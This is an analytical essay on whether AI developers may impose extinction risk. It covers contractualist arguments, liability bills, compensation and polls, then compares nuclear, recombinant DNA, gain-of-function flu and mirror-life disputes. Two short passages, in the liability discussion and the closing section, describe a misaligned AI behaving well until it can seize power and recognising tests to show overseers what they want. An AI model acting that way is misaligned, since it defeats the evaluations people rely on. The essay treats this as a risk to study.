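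Contractualists disagree about whether to judge risks in advance or by their expected results. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but lives under a flight path. Ten million people live in such places, and each has a one in a million chance of severe injury from falling debris. Jeb's complaint about this tiny risk, judged in advance, is weaker than a passenger's complaint about a ban on flying. But somebody will probably lose an arm, which is far worse than missing a flight, so the victim's complaint is stronger if we judge by the expected results. According to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019), Scanlon originally judged principles by their results but later came to favour judging them in advance.

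Johann Frick also judges risks in advance. In *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015), he imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, when only one of two vaccines can be made. The first would save every child but paralyse one of each child's legs. The second would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. Frick thinks the second is the right choice because it offers every child the better prospect, even though about a thousand children would die.

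The two approaches differ less on extinction. Falling debris will almost certainly hurt someone, whereas an AI system with a 10 percent risk of causing extinction will probably kill nobody, though it might kill everybody. Endörfer suggests that contractualists who look at results should count a harm in full only if someone is nearly certain to suffer it. They too might then treat each person's complaint as one about a 10 percent chance of death. That is 100,000 times Jeb's chance of injury, so people's ready acceptance of aeroplanes overhead does little to justify the AI risk.

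Improving everyone's prospects may not be enough to justify a policy either. Scanlon considered a rule for choosing a few people at random and forcing them into painful, dangerous medical experiments. The rule might improve everyone's prospects by advancing medicine, but experimenting on unwilling people still seems wrong. This is a problem for Frick's approach and for anyone who thinks a longer life expectancy settles whether a company may launch superintelligence.

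### Does refusing AI also impose deaths?

People who die of cancer while AI is delayed did not consent to the delay. In Frick's example, refusing both vaccines would kill every child. An optimist can argue that refusing AI would similarly lead to the deaths of people it would have saved.

Contractualism strengthens this reply. Suppose launching an AI carries a 10 percent risk of killing everyone but would otherwise give a patient with one year to live 20 more. Launching raises her life expectancy by about 18 years. A healthy man with 50 years left, who would gain nothing from the AI, loses 5 years in expectation. Contractualists compare people one at a time, so her complaint against refusing to launch seems stronger than his complaint against launching, even if a billion others are in his position.

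The philosopher Tomi Francis gives more weight to the number of people affected. He argues for sometimes protecting very many people from a small risk of serious harm instead of protecting a few who would otherwise certainly suffer that harm.

The patient's claim is also weaker than it looks, because cancer, not the developer, would kill her. Most people think endangering someone needs a stronger justification than failing to save someone. For example, a surgeon may not take a kidney from someone who refuses, even if the patient who needs it will die without it.

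Frick's example also doesn't include a third, safer vaccine. The philosopher Yunmeng Cai, whom Endörfer quotes, thinks people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk. If narrow tools could find the same cure, the patient would have no reason to insist on superintelligence. But if the safer option took another ten years, she would die before it existed. The argument from consent is therefore most convincing against risks that developers could avoid without making sick people wait.

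### Making developers pay

Liability makes a developer pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. Suppose the developer in the invented example had to repay everyone else's full loss of 500. At a 10 percent risk, its expected gain would be 90 − 51 = 39, and everyone else's would be 18. The developer would still launch, but it would buy the precaution before launching, because the precaution costs 10 and would now be worth 30.5 to it.

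The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican in the US House of Representatives. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This liability rule closely matches the problem of misalignment, and it would cover victims who had never used the system. The draft is not law, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

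The sponsors also promise civil penalties for violations (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A penalty can deter a company as well as a lawsuit can, but the money usually goes to the government rather than to the people who were hurt.

Other proposals differ in what a victim would have to prove. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law, so a victim could sue over a defective design or a failure to warn. For catastrophic harm, a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers pay even if nobody could prove negligence or a defect. The RISE Act would instead give developers a conditional shield against liability and require them to be open about how they train their models, according to VentureBeat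 (2025).

Critics say that strict liability would hold back innovation. LawAI considers this the strongest argument against strict liability, but replies that the rule only makes developers pay for harm they cause. This reply is incomplete because developers rarely receive all the benefits they create. In the example, the developer would pay for the whole loss of 510 but receive only 100 of the gain of 120. It would therefore refuse to launch at any risk above 16 percent, although launching is worthwhile overall at any risk up to 19 percent. If it received only 20 of the 120, as might happen with a cheap cure, it would refuse any risk above 4 percent. A government could correct this by paying developers for benefits that the public receives.

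A company also cannot pay more than it has. If the developer could repay only 60 of the 500, the precaution would be worth 8.5 to it, so it would again skip the precaution. Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers could cover, but no insurer could cover the deaths of a billion people.

### Why compensation fails for extinction

Endörfer uses Robert Nozick's definition of full compensation, which leaves a person no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. In Endörfer's example, $500,000 fully compensates a farmer who loses an arm. No payment can fully compensate someone who has died, though her family can receive the money. After extinction there would be no family to receive compensation, no court to order it and no company to pay it. A law that made developers liable for extinction would therefore give them no more reason for caution than their own wish to live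 already does.

The remaining option is to pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance, which is $500,000 times the one-in-a-million risk, and nothing more if debris hits them. This has the same expected value as compensating the injured afterwards, but Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after his injury, that 50 cents had already compensated him.

Compensating everyone for a large risk of extinction would be unaffordable. If a life is worth $10 million, as in Jones's models, a 10 percent risk of death would require paying each person $1 million. For eight billion people, that is $8 quadrillion, more than 60 times the world's yearly output. A 0.01 percent risk would require $1,000 each, or $8 trillion. These figures are rough because governments in poorer countries put a lower value on a life, and people usually want more than a proportional payment for a large risk.

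A developer could instead promise the public a share of its gains. In the invented example, everyone else would break even if they received about 36 of the developer's 100 after a success, because 0.9 × 36 is about 32. This share would not compensate anyone for a catastrophe, but it would give people a better reason to accept the risk of one.

Liability for smaller accidents could also make extinction less likely. LawAI wants companies to face consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely. If a system escaped from a test and damaged a hospital's computers, a court could make the developer pay for some of the danger it created as well as for the computers. This works only if small accidents come first, and a system might behave well until it could seize power, so rules that apply before a launch are still necessary. The SAFE AI Act would let the government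 test models inside companies and block a release that looked unacceptably dangerous.

### Would public approval be enough?

A vote in favour of the launch would answer part of the argument from consent. Häggström wants approval from a solid majority of the world's population, and recent polls suggest that developers don't have that level of support even in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of American adults in September 2026 thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent thought too slowly. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

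Voters who oppose the present pace of AI development might still accept some bargains, and they may not have thought much about the terms. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes another September poll, in which voters of both parties wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide the future of AI. In the same poll, which an advocacy group commissioned, AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters cared about.

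Americans are also only about 4 percent of the people extinction would kill. Even a worldwide majority could treat the minority unfairly, for example by voting to force a few people into medical experiments. Approval would carry more weight if the terms were good for nearly everyone. In the invented example, people outside the company should vote against a launch at a 10 percent risk, but they might vote for it if they received 40 of the developer's 100, even though the system would be just as dangerous.

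## What do earlier disputes over dual-use technologies show?

A dual-use technology is one whose useful and harmful applications rest on the same knowledge or equipment. Long before the argument about AI, scientists and governments disputed whether to develop dual-use technologies that might save or end many lives. In the disputes over nuclear energy, recombinant DNA and mirror life, many of the people who gave the warnings also believed in the benefits, as Amodei does, or had once hoped for them. But in the dispute over altered influenza viruses, critics thought the research was both dangerous and not very useful.

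### Nuclear energy

By early 1946, people knew that atomic energy could kill on a huge scale, because two bombs had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the previous August. Many people also expected it to provide electricity and new medical treatments. The hard question was whether countries could have reactors without also getting bombs.

A US government committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, studied the control of atomic energy with a board of advisers led by David Lilienthal. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced by Atomic Archive, they concluded that peaceful and military development of atomic energy are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". Both require uranium, physicists and much the same plants, so if countries merely promised not to make bombs, others would have to trust them.

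The committee thought inspection would fail on its own. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon and know as much as the people running the plants, because they couldn't look for a method they had never heard of. A single plant of one type might need 300 inspectors. Few able scientists would want to spend their careers trying to catch other people cheating. Fear that a rival was cheating would also give each country a reason to cheat first.

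The committee therefore wanted an international authority to run the dangerous parts of the industry itself and leave the safer parts to individual countries. This would make inspection much simpler, because any national plant for enriching uranium would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also develop peaceful uses, which the committee thought would help it attract good staff. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added tougher terms, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

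People also disagreed about how soon other countries could build a bomb. Some Americans thought other countries lacked the necessary knowledge and industry, but many doubted this because scientists everywhere knew the basic physics. The doubters were proved right when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", a programme to share nuclear materials and expertise for medicine, farming and electricity. Countries would run their own reactors, promise to use them peacefully and accept some inspection. The 1946 committee had considered a similar arrangement hopeless.

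In 1955 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed, according to the Nuclear Museum. The agreement with Canada, which Abraham and Ramana quote, limited the reactor and its products to "peaceful purposes only". But running a reactor produces plutonium, which can be used in weapons, and the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes both suppliers' safeguards as weak.

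India insisted that "peaceful purposes" included explosions. The United States warned India in 1970 that it rejected this reading. In the diplomatic cable *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, Schneider (1974) mentions that warning and a Canadian regulator's 1972 opinion that India could easily divert enough material and pass off the loss as scrap. On 18 May 1974, the date of the cable, India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Abraham and Ramana point out that setting off a peaceful nuclear explosion is technically no different from setting off a bomb.

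The benefits and the danger of nuclear technology were both real, though each fell short of the boldest forecasts. In 1954 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission hoped for electricity "too cheap to meter". Reactors now supply a useful share of the world's electricity, about 9 percent, but it is not that cheap. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them in the 1970s.

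Nobody has settled the dispute over control. Under a treaty in force since 1970, most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. The 1946 committee saw "no prospect of security" in such a system, yet there has been no nuclear war in the more than 50 years since the treaty took effect. Either the committee was too pessimistic or the world has been lucky. Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar dispute with the "AI 2027" group over how widely to spread AI.

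In the later dispute over nuclear power stations, opponents often doubted that the electricity was worth the accidents and the waste, and people who lived near a reactor bore more of the risk than most of its customers did. But the governments that argued about the bomb in 1946 all wanted what atomic energy could provide.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Two research groups in California did the first experiments in 1972 and 1973. Biologists saw at once that the method could transform research and medicine, but nobody knew how microbes altered this way would behave if they escaped from a laboratory.

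In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes these as giving bacteria new types of antibiotic resistance and adding genes from animal viruses. Berg and his colleagues warned of infectious DNA whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance" (quoted in *Trust in Science*). Berg's own group had done some of the earliest work in the field he was worried about.

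About 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. They did not agree easily. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, now opposed the pause, as did Joshua Lederberg. The historian Luis Campos says the scientists didn't start on guidelines until lawyers brought up liability (reported in Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*).

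The Asilomar statement makes claims about both benefit and risk. According to *CRISPR as agent*, it predicts that the technique will "revolutionize the practice of molecular biology" and sets out four levels of physical containment for experiments with different risks. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* gives the two principles behind it: scientists should plan containment as part of every experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The second principle made the rules easy to change later, because a lower risk estimate justified lighter precautions.

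In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into guidelines for the institutions it funded, and private companies followed them voluntarily. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and American patients could get it from 1982. Until then, people with diabetes had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle.

Meanwhile the estimated danger fell. Experiments suggested that the weakened bacteria used in most laboratories would do badly outside them, and no epidemic followed as the research spread. The NIH loosened its rules within a few years. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, conclude that the fears of dangerous new microbes were "greatly overstated", but they still count the caution of 1975 as a success. These judgments are consistent because a precaution can be reasonable given what people knew at the time,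 even if the danger turns out to be small.

The two sides disagreed mainly about a factual question, how dangerous the microbes were, and research answered it. Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence depend on how quickly waiting lowers the risk. With recombinant DNA, a few years made an enormous difference, but mostly because research revealed that the microbes had been fairly safe from the start. If a technology really is dangerous, a few years of study might only produce a more accurate estimate of the danger.

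Critics also complain that Asilomar left out most of the people with a stake in the outcome. Brandt (2025), in *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, describes the discussions as taking place "largely behind closed doors" and argues that they narrowed a much broader debate. In the 1960s people had argued about whether biologists should try to redesign human beings at all. The geneticist Hermann Muller wanted to clone outstanding people and store the sperm of Nobel Prize winners. Some German philosophers and scientists saw such plans as a continuation of Nazi eugenics, an objection that better laboratory safety could not answer.

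Ethicists or patients might therefore have disagreed about values where the biologists disagreed about containment. The choice of guests may have similarly affected the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues. The organisers of a debate can make values seem unimportant by choosing who takes part.

The participants at Asilomar also paid little attention to weapons. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force a month after the meeting, but the Soviet Union secretly continued its programme for years. Accidents with altered bacteria proved less dangerous than Berg had feared, but deliberate misuse remained a serious danger.

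Rules can also outlast the fears that produced them. Around Boston, local laws on recombinant DNA multiplied even as worries about it faded. *Asilomar Goes Underground* explains that biotechnology companies and their investors liked predictable rules, while university scientists resented them. Predictability is a more innocent reason to welcome regulation than shutting out competitors, the motive Andreessen suspects in AI companies.

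### Altered influenza viruses

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that sometimes infects people. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread between people. That year, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States reported that they had made versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do.

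An American advisory board on biosecurity recommended in December 2011 that journals publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work. Flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but it lasted about a year. In March 2012 the board changed its mind after reviewing revised papers, although six members voted against full publication of Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

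In the dispute over H5N1 research, the two sides disagreed about the benefits. Fouchier and Kawaoka said their work showed that the virus could become transmissible between mammals, which some virologists had doubted. They also thought it would help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses and prepare vaccines sooner. Critics replied that officials test too few wild viruses, too slowly, for the work to help much in this way. They added that a mutation may have different effects in different strains, and that safer research could provide much of the same knowledge.

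The sides also disagreed greatly about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby based an estimate on past infections among workers in high-security laboratories, which had occurred at a rate of about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. They put the chance that an infection with a highly transmissible flu virus would spread widely at 5 to 60 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of 0.01 to about 0.1 percent that a laboratory would start a pandemic in any one year. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the top of both ranges, one laboratory would cause an average of 1.4 million deaths a year.

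Fouchier answered in 2015 that these figures came from other laboratories working on other microbes. His own laboratory had extra barriers, specially trained staff, vaccines and plans to isolate anyone exposed. Allowing for these precautions, he calculated that a pandemic would happen far less than once every 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million.

Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to an unusually careful one. But he reached his estimate by multiplying many small probabilities, and a single cause, such as a careless manager, could defeat several precautions at once. Suppose there is only a one in a thousand chance that his method is badly wrong, and that the true risk would then be Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure, 0.01 percent a year. The overall risk would be about one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times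 his estimate. An estimate as low as Fouchier's therefore mostly reflects confidence in the calculation.

Even people who agreed about the risk could have disagreed about whether the research was worthwhile, because they expected different benefits. At the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's ranges, a year of research would kill an average of 200 people. Someone who thinks it adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a vaccine that saves a million people would expect it to save 1,000 and support it, while someone who thinks the results will never reach vaccine makers would expect it to save nobody and oppose it.

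Much of this disagreement was about cause and effect, since the researchers and their critics both wanted to prevent pandemics. Some of it was about values, because people who value scientific understanding for its own sake will accept more risk to get it. The critics disputed the claimed benefit rather than accepting it and arguing about control. The argument from consent applies here too, because a pandemic would mostly kill people who had never heard of the experiments.

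Governments have not settled the dispute over "gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe new abilities. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the United States paused funding for some of this research on influenza and two other kinds of virus. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with special reviews of risky proposals. The argument became much more bitter after COVID-19, whose origin is still disputed.

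On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran. The order also suspended other federally funded work of this kind until the government had a new policy. The policy was due within 120 days, but the government missed that deadline.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would have all these parts reversed. Nobody has made one, and by most estimates it will take at least another decade.

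In February 2019 some 30 biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool", the biologist John Glass told Ornes. They hoped to learn how life began and to use the bacteria to make new drugs. The foundation then awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million for work towards mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

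Glass later noticed that nobody at the meeting was an expert on immunity or infectious disease. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to study the dangers of mirror life with money from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 he took his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman consulted other specialists with the same hope, but none of them could reassure him. The group that formed around the question set out to disprove that mirror life could threaten humanity. Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, joined the group and became convinced that the danger was real.

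In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues warn that immune systems, which recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, might fail to notice mirror bacteria. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also fail to control them. The group could not rule out a worst case in which mirror bacteria spread around the world and kill a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Scientists could design mirror bacteria that need special food from a laboratory, but others could later remove this safeguard.

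Adamala and colleagues considered the benefits of mirror bacteria "relatively limited". Mirror molecules may work well as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without living mirror cells. The researchers recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence shows they would be safe, and that research on useful mirror molecules continue.

In BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, Sebastian Oehm, another co-author of the warning, says that mirror molecules are very useful and fairly safe, while mirror bacteria would be dangerous and not very useful. He thinks this makes the debate easier than most. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief from March 2026, draws the same distinction. People who want AI tools without superintelligence hope to separate benefits from dangers in a similar way, but they would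 give up many large benefits.

Suppose mirror bacteria would save $10 billion in drug production, and that the worst case would kill all eight billion people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss would be $80 quadrillion, so the savings would justify the risk only if the chance of that outcome were below roughly one in eight million. A scientist who thinks a catastrophe extremely unlikely could therefore still agree that nobody should build mirror bacteria. For AI, the lowest risk limit Jones calculated for a single gamble was much higher, at 1.9 percent, because he assumed AI would make people far richer.

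Some scientists doubt the danger of mirror bacteria. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist, ranks it at about "position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The biochemist David Perrin observes that some mirror molecules have provoked strong immune reactions in animals, and that several antibiotics should work on mirror cells. Nobody can test the worst case directly without making the bacteria, but researchers can test Perrin's point about immune reactions by studying how immune systems respond to separate mirror molecules.

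The sharpest disagreement is about where to stop. Adamala would draw the line at mirror ribosomes, mirror-image versions of the cell parts that build proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, wants to develop them because they might produce drugs more efficiently, and he thinks mirror organisms are far beyond present science. If mirror life is a long way off, banning mirror ribosomes would block useful research and add little safety. Oehm prefers a wide margin, because stopping just before the final step would leave no room for mistakes.

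The warning has had quick results. In 2025 two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research to create mirror bacteria had stopped. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would be safe enough. UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, has recommended a worldwide moratorium on such work, and several foundations refuse to fund it.

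A warning is easier to trust from people who give up their own projects than from people who gain by it. Glass said the arguments made him feel ill because they implied that 20 years of his work might contribute to a disaster. This sincerity does not prove the warning is right about immune systems, but suspicion of motives, a large part of the argument about AI companies, has less force here.

Voluntary restraint may not last. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect that some people may still pursue mirror life because they reject the warnings, trust their own precautions or want a weapon. They argue that prevention has to come first, because containment might become impossible with the first successful experiment. They therefore want the United States to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects that another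 country is doing so. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* describes a group with American, South African, European and Chinese leaders that is drafting recommendations for governments.

### The four cases compared

| | Nuclear energy | Recombinant DNA | Altered influenza | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Were the benefits real?** | Yes, but smaller than some hoped | Yes, very large | Disputed | Probably modest |
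| **Was the danger real?** | Yes | Smaller than feared for accidents; misuse still a threat | Disputed by a factor of millions | Unknown; possibly extreme |
| **Did the sides differ over timing?** | Yes, over how soon rivals would have the bomb | Little | Little | Yes, over how close mirror life is |
| **Over control?** | Yes, this was the main dispute | Yes, over how much containment was enough | Yes, over whether laboratories could prevent escapes | Partly, over which research to stop |
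| **Over who bears the cost?** | Later, over power stations | Yes, outside the scientific meetings | Yes | Little, since a release could harm everyone |
| **Over the value of the benefits?** | Little in 1946; more over power stations | Little among biologists; more among the public | Yes, sharply | Little for the bacteria; some for ribosomes |
| **What settled it?** | Nothing fully; treaties and inspections limit the danger | Evidence and experience | Nothing so far | Near-agreement not to build; few binding rules |

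People argued about control or containment in every case, which fits the evidence about AI. But in the influenza dispute, they disagreed just as sharply about whether the technology was worth having. The public also raised questions about values that specialists had left out, so a dispute can look purely factual when only specialists take part.

Evidence settled only one of the four disputes, the one over recombinant bacteria. Conditions there were favourable, because scientists could run small, contained and mostly harmless experiments and learn something useful from each. Researchers can't safely test whether a mirror bacterium would spread around the world, and they learn almost nothing about a risk of one in 10,000 a year by watching a laboratory go ten years without an accident.

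### Limits of the analogy

Four cases are too few to support a general law, and they are not a random sample. All became famous because scientists or officials raised the alarm. Many technologies did harm before anyone debated them. For example, chlorofluorocarbons, used in refrigerators and spray cans, had already damaged the ozone layer by the time governments restricted them. Other warnings did not come true and were soon forgotten. A different choice of cases could make warnings look more or less justified.

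People can look back only on dangers that humanity survived, so they can easily underestimate how large the risks were. If each of four technologies had carried a 10 percent risk of human extinction, humanity would have had about a 66 percent chance of surviving all four. The survivors would have seen the same perfect record as if the risks had been zero. Humanity's survival so far is therefore weak evidence that extinction was never likely. Smaller accidents are better evidence, because people survive to record them. Lipsitch and Inglesby used laboratory infections in this way, and historians of the Cold War can study false alarms of nuclear attack.

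AI also differs from all four technologies because a misaligned system could have goals and plan how to achieve them. Plutonium has no goals, and although viruses and bacteria reproduce and evolve, which makes them hard to recall after an escape, they cannot form a plan or work out what their keepers want to see. When altered bacteria did badly outside the laboratory, biologists could take the result at face value. An AI system might recognise a test, so reassuring experiments like those that calmed fears about recombinant DNA would be weaker evidence that a superintelligence is safe.
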